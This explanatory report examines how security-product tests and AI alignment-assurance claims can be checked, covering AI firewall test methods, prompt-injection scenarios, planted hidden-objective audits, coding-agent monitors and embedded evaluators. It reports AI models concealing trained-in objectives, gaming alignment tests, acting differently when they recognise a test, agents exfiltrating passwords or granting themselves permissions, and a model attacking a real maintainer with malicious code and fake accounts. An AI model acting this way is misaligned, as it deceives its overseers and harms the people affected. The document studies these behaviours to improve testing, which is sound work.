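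NSS Labs openly accepts software that customers can't install yet. *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025) says the vendor must have scheduled it for general release within 90 days. The announcement gives the version number of the Palo Alto firewall software the lab tested on these terms and tells customers with older versions to request the new one. This is very different from what Qihoo did, but a reader who looks only at the score could still assume it describes the product on sale.

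The same episode shows that testing can improve products. At the start of November 2025, NSS Labs found ways to get attacks past firewalls from Palo Alto and Fortinet. Both companies changed their software, and new tests confirmed that the fixes worked before the end of the month.

### Rules for testers, and a fight over them

Vendors and labs founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, after years of arguments about whether tests were fair. Its first principles were hard to object to, for example that tests should be unbiased, open about their methods and statistically valid. In 2018 its members adopted a voluntary protocol that sets out what labs that follow it must tell vendors and the public.

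SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the plan for the AI firewall test, includes the promises a lab makes under this protocol. The lab must announce the test on AMTSO's website and analyse all products "fairly and equally". It must also tell participants about any known imbalance in the design and disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest. It may charge vendors for taking part, but it can't charge extra for being a test subject.

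These rules cover the lab's conduct, and a lab could follow all of them while sending each guardrail only ten easy prompts. They are still useful because a buyer can look up the plan and see what the lab intended before it knew the results.

Vendors make up much of AMTSO's membership, which led NSS Labs to accuse them of using the protocol to control the labs that test their products. NSS Labs was already in a dispute with CrowdStrike over a test when it made the accusation.

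In February 2017, NSS Labs was about to publish a comparison of products that protect laptops and other devices. CrowdStrike had previously paid the lab for private testing but did not want to be in the public comparison, so NSS Labs obtained the software through another company. CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication, arguing in part that the lab had broken the software's terms of use, but the judge refused. NSS Labs published the comparison with CrowdStrike in its lowest category, "Caution", and noted that CrowdStrike had cut off the lab's access before testing was complete.

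NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019. The lab withdrew the results and apologised, admitting that the test was incomplete and that the product's prevention features had not been properly switched on. So for two years, buyers could read a poor rating that the lab later called inaccurate. If CrowdStrike had checked its settings before the test, as vendors can under AMTSO's protocol, the mistake would probably have been found earlier. But if a vendor can keep its product out of every test it dislikes, buyers have only the vendor's own figures.

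In September 2018, during that dispute, NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under US competition law. It alleged that vendors had agreed to refuse tests by labs that did not follow the protocol. AMTSO denied this and said that its standard was voluntary. NSS Labs dropped the case the following year, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. Labs still have reason to worry, because if all the large vendors insist on the same rules, even without an agreement between them, a lab that rejects those rules has little to test.

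NSS Labs closed in October 2020, blaming the pandemic. Its former chief executive, Vikram Phatak, then founded CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that publishes product ratings. NSS Labs has since returned, with Phatak in charge again, and it carried out the November 2025 firewall tests as CyberRatings.org's partner.

### MITRE's tests without a winner

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, tried to avoid such fights by not giving products overall scores or rankings. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that hackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018, MITRE's staff copy the known methods of a particular hacking group step by step, for example by stealing a password and then using it to reach another computer. For each step, MITRE publishes whether each product raised an alert that named the technique, raised a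 vaguer alert, kept only a raw record, or detected nothing. It also notes whether the vendor had to change the product's settings before the product detected the step.

Vendors worked out their own scores from the results. Suppose an attack has 80 steps. One product records all 80 but names the technique in only 50 of them, while a rival names the technique in 70 and misses the other ten. The first vendor can advertise "100% visibility" and the second can advertise the most precise alerts. Both claims are true, and a buyer who sees only the advertisements will think each product did best. After the 2024 round, Palo Alto Networks advertised 100% detection, and SentinelOne advertised 100% detection with 88% fewer alerts than the median vendor.

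MITRE made the evaluation more demanding in 2024 by also measuring false alarms and the number of alerts each product raised. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part the next year, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. The number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

The companies' explanation is plausible, since preparing for an evaluation takes engineers away from other work. A vendor that has already advertised a 100% result also has little to gain from entering again. Buyers lose the three companies' results, and the remaining vendors compare themselves with a smaller and possibly weaker field.

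### SecureIQLab's plan for AI firewalls

SecureIQLab's plan, dated 4 March 2026, lists 18 products the lab considered for its test. They include Akamai's and Cloudflare's AI firewalls, Check Point's Lakera, Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS, F5's AI runtime security and Google's Model Armor. The list does not include Amazon's and Microsoft's guardrails, which appear in several of the comparisons described earlier.

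The plan has 32 scenarios in four groups.

| Group | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Prompt injection disguised by a code or another language; a flood of requests |
| Output | 13 | One customer's data appearing in another's session; invented references |
| Retrieval | 3 | A document with hidden instructions that the AI system later looks up |
| False positives | 8 | An invoice number mistaken for a password; a 16-digit number mistaken for a payment card |

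The false-positive group is the best part of the plan. It consists of harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a staff training text about prompt injection or a workplace policy on harassment. An insurer's traffic is full of claim numbers, long contracts and descriptions of violence, so these requests are much more relevant to it than recipes or maths questions. But like the harmless items in DKnownAI's comparison, they can't show the false-positive rate on the insurer's everyday traffic.

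Some of the output scenarios seem to test more than the firewall. One checks whether "the application" properly encodes web code written by the model, and another checks whether database queries are made safe before they run. Programmers normally build both protections into the application. If the test application already has them, a firewall that does nothing could appear to succeed.

The lab will install each product with its vendor's recommended settings, without further tuning. Many customers would use the products this way, and it prevents a vendor's engineers from adjusting their product to the test. But vendors may choose different defaults because they have different ideas of what customers want. One might ship its product in a strict mode and another in a mode that only records attacks. A comparison at default settings would then partly measure those choices, as it did when Wavestone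 found two guardrails that flagged every prompt and one that flagged none.

The attacks combine automated scripts with attempts by human testers, and some take several turns. SecureIQLab runs each test case several times, which is sensible because an AI system may respond differently to the same prompt. The plan doesn't give the number of runs or the number of prompts in each scenario, and without the number of prompts, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't explain how to score a product that blocks an attack in two runs out of three.

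The test has two other limits for the insurer. The plan follows OWASP's 2025 list of risks, not the 2026 edition. It also excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents and for MCP, a common way of connecting AI models to tools. One scenario covers unsafe use of plugins, but a good result would be weak evidence that the firewall can stop the insurer's chatbot, which can send email, from emailing the wrong person.

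The lab's procedure for checking settings and handling disputes might have prevented the CrowdStrike affair. Vendors had until 1 May 2026 to confirm that the lab had set up their products correctly. Testing was due to start on 18 May and the review of results on 22 June. Vendors had two weeks after receiving their results to dispute them with evidence. The lab would repeat tests only where it had confirmed a mistake in the settings, and would apply any change in scoring to every vendor.

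A vendor can also ask to leave, but only if its product is outside the scope of the test or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing the result would not serve the public interest. The results then list the product as "Participant, not tested" or "Tested, not published", depending on when the vendor left. Vendors can ask to leave until the end of the dispute phase, when they will already have seen their scores. The labels make this less of a problem, because a buyer who sees "Tested, not published" can ask the vendor for the result. The buyer would not know to ask if the lab listed only the products that passed.

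SecureIQLab funds the test itself and will sell vendors the right to use their results in marketing. According to the plan, the lab has no known conflicts of interest in choosing the vendors. A buyer would also want to know which of the 18 vendors pay the lab for other work. At least one does, since F5 hired SecureIQLab to test its AI Guardrails product separately.

The plan contains a clerical error that could confuse anyone who checks it. Its signed promises give the AMTSO test number as TP158, which belongs to the lab's cloud firewall test. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists the AI test as TP193.

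### How two different products can both score 77.5

For each attack, SecureIQLab gives a product one of four scores.

| What the product does | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks the attack without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs the attack but lets it through | 25% |
| Neither blocks nor logs the attack | 0% |

Suppose the insurer is considering two firewalls. With equal weight for every attack, firewall A blocks and logs 60% of them, blocks another 20% without logging them, logs 10% without blocking them and misses the last 10% completely. Its score is

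0.60 × 100 + 0.20 × 75 + 0.10 × 25 + 0.10 × 0 = 77.5

Firewall B blocks and logs 77.5% of the attacks and misses the other 22.5% completely. It also scores 77.5.

Firewall A blocks 80% of attacks and firewall B blocks 77.5%. They differ more in how many attacks get through without leaving a trace, which is 10% for firewall A and more than twice that for firewall B. But firewall A leaves no useful record of a quarter of the attacks it blocks, so the insurer might not realise that somebody was trying one method after another. Which product is better depends on whether the insurer has staff who read the logs.

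The formula can be written more simply. If *P* is the percentage of attacks that a product blocks and *D* is the percentage that it logs, its score is

0.75*P* + 0.25*D*

Firewall A has *P* = 80 and *D* = 70, so it scores 60 + 17.5 = 77.5. Blocking counts three times as much as logging, which is a reasonable choice for a firewall but not the only one. A monitor that logged every attack and blocked none would score 25. A product with the same score as Firewall A could block as few as 70% of attacks, if it logged every one, or as many as 100%, if it logged only 10%. The lab could remove this ambiguity by publishing *P* and *D* separately.

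Scores near the top of the scale are much less ambiguous. F5 advertises a SecureIQLab security score of 98.36% for AI Guardrails. If the lab used this formula, the product blocked between 97.8% and 100% of the attacks.

The 75% score could also credit a firewall for the language model's own refusal. If the firewall misses a harmful prompt but the model behind it refuses to answer, a tester who looks only at the reply and the firewall's log would see a failed attack that left no record, and might give the firewall 75%. Unit 42's test showed that this effect could be large unless the lab checks whether each prompt reached the model.

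It is also unclear how the eight false-positive scenarios affect the result. The four scores describe attacks, and blocking a harmless request isn't a success. SecureIQLab says it weights its scores by risk and relevance to businesses, but it doesn't publish the weights. If all 32 scenarios counted equally and a product got zero for each harmless scenario it blocked, an unusable firewall that blocked and logged everything would still score 75%, only slightly less than firewalls A and B. So the insurer should ask for the false-positive results separately, whatever the overall score.

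SecureIQLab gives a second score for operational efficiency, which covers areas such as installation, policy settings and links to other security software. It uses the same four steps of 100%, 75%, 25% and 0%, but examiners assign them by judgement, using descriptions such as "Functional but Manual". These judgements could help the people who will run the firewall. If an advertisement combined them with the security score, the result would be harder to interpret than either score alone.

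### How NSS Labs' method differs

NSS Labs calls the same kind of product an "AI Protection System" and published its method on 28 April 2026. NSS Labs (2026) lists eight dimensions:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and their use of tools
- logging and auditing
- speed and capacity
- compatibility with different AI models

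The agent dimension helps the insurer because SecureIQLab leaves out dedicated agent firewalls. A month earlier, NSS Labs (2026) had described a draft with seven dimensions, which did not include compatibility. It also named Keysight, which makes testing equipment, as its lead partner.

The lab says it will run hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Variations on one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so a buyer should check the results to see how many different methods the lab used.

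Vendors don't get "full visibility" of the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test, though they may still get partial visibility. SecureIQLab's plan names all its scenarios but refers readers to the lab for details. Knowing a scenario's name does less harm than knowing its prompts, because a vendor that trains on the exact prompts may raise its score without improving its product. A vendor that reads only that a scenario involves 16-digit numbers can improve its product by teaching it to tell a claim number from a payment card number.

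The largest difference is that NSS Labs will test each product on the features its vendor publicly documents. The lab doesn't expect any product to have every capability in the method and says it doesn't aim to declare a single winner. This is fair to a company that sells a good filter for chat messages and has never claimed to protect agents, and it suits buyers who plan to combine several products.

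The drawback is that two products' scores may cover different tests. For example, one vendor might document only chat filtering and score 98%, while another documents protection in all eight areas and averages 90%. The second product may filter chats just as well and also provide some protection for agents, but the first has the better number to advertise. A vendor could also raise its score by removing a weak feature from its documentation before the test. To avoid misleading buyers, the lab would need to show "not tested" beside each missing feature as clearly as it shows the scores. SecureIQLab takes a similar approach. It lets vendors choose some areas in advance and discloses the ones they skipped.

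Companies that sell AI guardrails have helped shape the discussion of how to test them. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft supported a white paper in which NSS Labs recommends independent, adversarial testing of guardrails. According to the white paper, many companies' AI systems fail basic tests of this kind. That may be true, but the conclusion also suits a lab that sells testing and companies that sell guardrails. Vendors know a lot about how their products fail, so their involvement isn't a reason to dismiss the paper. But a framework written with their help may focus most on problems their products can already solve.

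### What the labs have published so far

SecureIQLab planned to publish its comparison of AI firewalls on 20 July 2026, but as of early December, neither it nor NSS Labs appears to have released comparative results. SecureIQLab's plan allows it to change its dates, for example to give vendors time to repair a flaw, so a missed date wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. NSS Labs had announced no results by the end of June, when its method was two months old. When results appear, AMTSO's website is a good place to check which products took part. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), which covers an antivirus test published in August, names 15 vendors and includes a statement from the lab.

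NSS Labs' reports on other products give some idea of what to expect. Its *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) describes a test of a service that filters company internet traffic. It reports that the product blocked 4,807 of 4,873 malware samples and wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate ones. Buyers need these counts to check the report's percentages. Most are correct, but the report gives an "exploit block rate" of 99.05% beside the counts "311 of 317", which come to 98.1%. The lab may have given serious attacks more weight, since it says the product missed only attacks rated low. Without the counts, a reader would have assumed that 99.05% was the simple share of exploits blocked.

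The scores that F5 advertises seem to be the only AI firewall results from either lab that a buyer can see. F5 says that SecureIQLab tested AI Guardrails with 19,679 attacks, and the score of 98.36% appears to come from that test. If SecureIQLab used the formula from its public plan, up to about 430 of those attacks could have got through. The 19,679 cases are all attacks, so they can't provide a false-positive rate. F5 commissioned the test and could have chosen not to advertise a bad result. Other vendors may have paid for similar tests and not published their poor scores.

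F5 also advertises a comparison with and without its guardrail. In SecureIQLab's test of F5's wider security platform, effectiveness against attacks on language models rose from 19% to 97% when the lab added AI Guardrails. This is the right kind of comparison, but the starting point was F5's protection for websites and the programming interfaces behind them, which wasn't built to recognise prompt injection, so a large improvement is unsurprising. The insurer would learn more if the starting point were its own model, either with no guardrail or with the filter it already gets from its cloud provider.

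Results from SecureIQLab's public test would allow a fairer comparison between vendors. But the plan froze the products' settings by 1 May, so the insurer should ask each vendor which version the lab tested and whether customers can still buy it.

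## How can claims to detect or rule out misaligned AI behaviour be tested?

A lab can test an AI firewall by writing an attack, sending it and checking whether the product blocks it. Misaligned behaviour, the subject of alignment assurance, is harder to test for because the tester usually doesn't know what form it would take or what would trigger it, and might not recognise it.

The value of alignment assurance depends largely on how well the vendor guesses where to look for misbehaviour. Suppose the insurer's chatbot misleads customers to keep payouts low, but only in one in ten conversations about claims over $100,000. If one conversation in 500 involves a claim that large, the chatbot misleads a customer once in 5,000 conversations. A tester who read 1,000 conversations at random would have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the tester guessed that large claims were the trigger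 and staged 30 conversations about them, the chance of catching the chatbot at least once would be 96%.

Testers may also lack *ground truth*, the labels they treat as correct when they score a tool. A reviewer can usually tell whether a document contains a prompt injection by reading it, but a wrong answer about a policy could be a simple error rather than misalignment. If 31 of the chatbot's 40 wrong answers favoured the insurer, chance would be a poor explanation, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give 31 or more heads about once in 3,000 tries. But the model might have learned this bias from insurers' letters in its training data, without having any aim.

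A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons outsiders can't learn enough by testing only the finished model. Apollo sells evaluation services, but Cotra (2026), who has less to gain, is also pessimistic. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

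### Planting a fault for examiners to find

Researchers can get around the lack of ground truth by creating some. They train a fault into a model and see whether examiners who don't know about it can find it. A sound test would go like this:

1. One team, the planters, chooses a fault and writes down what it is and what would count as finding it.
2. The planters train the fault into a model, and usually train the model to deny it as well.
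3. They check that the model really has the fault, and prepare similar models without one.
4. They give all the models to the examiners, with a fixed amount of time and the same access that the examiners would have in a real job.
5. The examiners report what, if anything, is wrong with each model.
6. The planters compare the reports with the description from step 1. They count how many faults the examiners found, how long each took, and how many sound models the examiners accused.

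The sound models in step 3 are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can count false accusations. The description in step 1 matters because a vague report, such as "the model is sometimes too eager to please", could otherwise match many faults afterwards. Whoever plants the faults could publish a hash of the description beforehand, as a tester can for a private test set.

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers trained a language model on made-up documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit most of them, and finally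 to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just a list of tricks.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study its weights (the numbers it had learned) and its training data all discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, as a customer can, did not.

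This result is encouraging for examiners with full access, but it involved only one fault and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The training data also contained documents that described the flaws, so a team could find strong clues by searching it. Training data probably wouldn't describe a hidden aim that a model had developed by accident.

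*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including flattering deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. The examiner is an AI agent, and the researchers can change which tools it has, so they can repeat the same investigation with and without a particular tool to see whether it helps.

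The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under examination. Buyers could use this method too, because it takes only a customer's access. The result also suggests that the fourth team in the 2025 experiment might have done better with other methods. Conmy and colleagues also found that some tools did well when tested alone but didn't help the agent find more faults, so a vendor's demonstration of a tool is weak evidence that its audits work. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, a vendor that reported its success rate on them would also need to test some models without one to show how often it raises false alarms.

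### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A vendor's claim that its examiners find 80% of planted faults could be true even if they find far fewer natural ones. *AuditBench* gives some reason to worry about this, because success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent did better on models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents than on models that had learned it from demonstrations. Better training against confessing made the behaviour even harder to find. Since results depended so much on how a fault was planted, they could easily be different again for a fault that nobody planted.

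Natural faults might be easier to find than planted ones in some ways. Developers don't normally train their models to hide natural faults, and these faults might show up in many situations, while a planted fault may be confined to one.

There is a stronger argument that natural faults are harder to find than planted ones. Developers test their models before release and try to remove the faults they discover, so the remaining faults are ones those tests missed. An assurance company that uses similar tests will probably miss them too. Natural faults can also be weak or inconsistent, and an examiner can't be sure there are any to find, whereas examiners in a planted-fault test may keep looking because they are fairly sure there is one.

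This difference affects how much a clean report should reassure the insurer. With its earlier one-in-ten suspicion and no false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden fault to one in 46 if the examiners find 80% of natural faults, but only to one in 16 if they find 40%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, so it seems reasonable to treat a vendor's success rate on planted faults as an upper limit on its success rate on natural ones.

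A tester could give examiners an old model with a natural fault that came to light only after release, without naming the model, and see whether they found the fault. Obscure cases would work best, because the examiners might recognise the model or remember reading about the fault. Estimating a success rate would take many such models.

### How soon a monitor raises the alarm

Monitors are easier to test because they look for bad actions, and testers can agree on what those are without knowing the agent's aim. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on records of AI coding agents at work. They collected 127 patterns of misconduct from security incidents and their own experience, and had AI models turn them into pairs of records. In each pair, one record shows the agent doing its task properly, and the other shows it starting the same task but at some point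 misbehaving, for example by copying passwords to an outside address. Reviewers with security backgrounds checked each record and the step at which the misconduct began.

The main test used 108 misbehaving runs and 108 clean ones, based on incidents that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors. The best of the four monitors was GPT-4.1 mini, an ordinary language model instructed to judge each step. It flagged 103 of the 108 misbehaving runs (95.4%) and 6 of the 108 clean ones (5.6%).

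Half the runs in that test were bad, far more than a company should see in real use. Felicia and colleagues therefore calculated that about 60% of the monitor's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of runs were bad, the share in a larger collection they had also built. This projection relies on the small test, which produced only six false alarms. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1% to 11.7%, which would make between 42% and 80% of alerts correct.

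The 8.1% failure rate may also be too high. The paper calls it conservative because failure rates on other benchmarks are 24% or higher, but researchers designed those benchmarks to bring out failures. If 1% of the insurer's runs went wrong, only about 15% of the monitor's alerts would be correct.

*StepShield*'s main contribution is a measure of timing. An alert counts as early if it comes at the first bad step or within the next three. If *s* is the first bad step and *a* is the step at which the monitor raises its alert, this means

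*s* ≤ *a* ≤ *s* + 3

The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected runs in which the alert was early. An alert before step *s* doesn't count, since the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
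| The two combined | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |
| 23 categories of forbidden action | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |

The monitor with 847 patterns shows why timing is worth measuring. Its detection rate was 86%, but it raised its alerts five steps too soon on average, because harmless code often matched its patterns. Its early intervention rate was 23%, slightly worse than the 24% expected from alerts at random moments. The false-positive rate was already enough to reveal the problem, though, because at the 8.1% base rate, an alert from this monitor would raise the chance that a run is bad only to 8.9%.

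The ordinary detection rate counts any alert in a bad run as a detection, even one that comes before the misconduct. About 7% of the best monitor's detections were premature. The early intervention rate leaves out the runs that a monitor missed completely. A buyer can multiply it by the detection rate to get the share of all bad runs that the monitor caught in time, which was about 85% for the best monitor.

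Three steps may also be too long to wait. If an agent is slowly copying a large database, an alert after three steps could save most of the data, but the insurer's chatbot can email a customer's file in one step. The monitors in this test saw each action before the agent carried it out, so an alert at the first bad step could have prevented the harm. Half or more of the best monitor's alerts came by that step. It was weaker on the kinds of misconduct the insurer would care most about. All its alerts about destructive actions were early, but only 78% of those about data theft were, and 72% of those about agents giving themselves extra permissions. Each of these figures comes from about 18 runs.

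The main doubt is whether the runs were realistic. AI models wrote them on request, and the researchers acknowledge that the records are cleaner than real logs. An AI model asked to write about a misbehaving agent may produce misconduct that another AI model can easily spot. The 95.4% result is good evidence that a language model judges such records better than a list of patterns does, but much weaker evidence of how many real incidents the same monitor would catch. It also covers only agents that write code.

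### When a model passes the test but hasn't changed

Suppose an assurance company finds that a model deceives customers in 20% of staged conversations. The developer retrains the model, and it deceives nobody when the company repeats the test. The retraining may have made the model more honest in general, or only in conversations like those in the test.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found examples of both in experiments on older Claude models, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model on cases like those in a test, its score on that test improved, but it did no better in separate audits. They had more success with training that looked quite different from the test. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

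So an improved score means more if the training didn't resemble the test. The insurer should ask what the developer trained the model on after the first failure, and whether the model also improved on someone else's test. The same experiments show why "we fixed every problem the auditors found" is a weak claim by itself, even if true.

Anthropic's researchers don't regard the problem as solved for newer models. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general remark gives no failure rate, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own methods. Cotra makes the related point that when companies publish good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether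 the model did well because training taught it to game them.

Good scores are even harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, as an incident at the UK's AISI shows. In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how AISI replayed the scenario to find out why the model did this.

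The model may have attacked because it thought the target was part of an exercise. But when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. This replay makes the explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out, because the model may not have believed what it was told. When AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. An assurance company that mainly interviews a model about its values could therefore get good answers from a model that acts badly.

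Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the lower attack rate less reassuring. Suppose a newer model attacks in 4 of 100 replays and says in 60 of the 100 that it is being tested. If all four attacks happened in the other 40 replays, the attack rate there is 10%, which is closer to what a customer might see. Testers should report both this rate and the overall 4%. Even the 10% could be too low, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, even in its reasoning.

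### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Examiners did better when they had a model's weights and training data, so the best evidence about alignment may come from people to whom the developer gives that access. Until recently, outsiders mostly saw versions of a model shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers early and final versions of its o3 model and reported on their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

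In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators into their offices. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

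| | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (four assessors) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | A few agreed questions for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information |
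| Delay | METR published its first reports three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |

Two sets of METR reviews show the change at Anthropic most clearly. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto their review or redact any of it, though it made no redactions. For its November reviews, METR had much deeper access and different terms. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers.

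When evaluators get more access, they see more that the company wants to keep secret, so readers may see a smaller share of the evidence. METR had the right to describe the redactions, which partly makes up for this. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which means another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

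The arrangement did allow METR to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. The review concerns AI's role in research, not hidden aims, but it suggests that METR doesn't simply repeat what the company tells it.

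OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of their work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results), including failures OpenAI's monitors may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone could detect it.

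Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of some of OpenAI's alignment tests by Transluce's staff, who can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models. They can ask for more access, and will report what they asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models. The public would therefore not learn about the worst behaviour they found if it were in one of those models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would read about it in the unredacted report.

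Apollo has a different restriction. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

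Buyers and regulators can compare the two companies' terms with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others signed in September. The conditions include access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and time-limited redactions that protect only critical interests such as intellectual property and security. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from these conditions, but it's hard to see how an evaluator could do the job well without most of them.

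Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to meeting the condition on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce itself states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The conditions allow redactions to protect research secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether each of Anthropic's redactions was necessary. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

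A METR report on Anthropic can show whether people with wide access and freedom to disagree found the company's account of a risk convincing. Readers can't check the reasoning where the evidence is missing. A METR report on OpenAI can support firmer claims about a narrower subject. If METR finds misconduct that OpenAI's monitors missed in the training run, that would be strong evidence of a gap in the monitoring. If METR finds none, the result applies only to that run and the searches METR made.

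Neither kind of report can show that a model has no hidden aims, and the evaluators would need to test their methods on models with planted faults to show how far a clean result can be trusted. The reports also don't cover the insurer's chatbot, which has its own instructions and tools. An assurance company could examine that chatbot directly, but the insurer rents the underlying model and can't hand over its weights or training data. The examiners would have the same access as the team that failed in 2025, so the insurer should ask how many planted faults the examiners have found with that access alone.

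## What can regulators do about false or unproven safety claims?

A guardrail vendor that refuses to show the insurer its test records would find it harder to refuse a regulator. Regulators can act against false or unproven advertising after a product goes on sale, as US agencies do. They can also require checks before sale, as the European Union will for some AI systems.

### Evidence before advertising

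The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its *substantiation* rule, an advertiser must have enough evidence for a factual claim when making it. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) traces the rule to a case involving the drug company Pfizer, in which the FTC said that finding out whether a product works should not be an "economic gamble" for the customer.

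The FTC can win a case against a guardrail's maker by showing that the maker had no good basis for the miss rate it claimed. It doesn't have to prove that the guardrail misses more attacks than that. In a policy statement that commissioners still cite, the FTC (1984) says that a company without such a basis breaks the law even if later tests support the claim. In practice, the agency often won't bring a case if the claim turns out to be true.

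How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the company must have tests that prove the claim. If it mentions no particular evidence, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much the company needs.

| Factor | How it might apply to the insurer's guardrail |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | "Blocks 99% of prompt injections" needs measurements, while "easy to install" needs much less |
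| Product | A guardrail that protects medical records needs stronger evidence than one that filters swear words |
| Consequences if the claim is false | A stranger could obtain customers' files |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Buyers could pick out the better product |
| Cost of getting the evidence | Another 1,000 test prompts cost little, but weeks of work by expert attackers cost a lot |
| Amount of evidence that experts think reasonable | Experts have not agreed on a standard |

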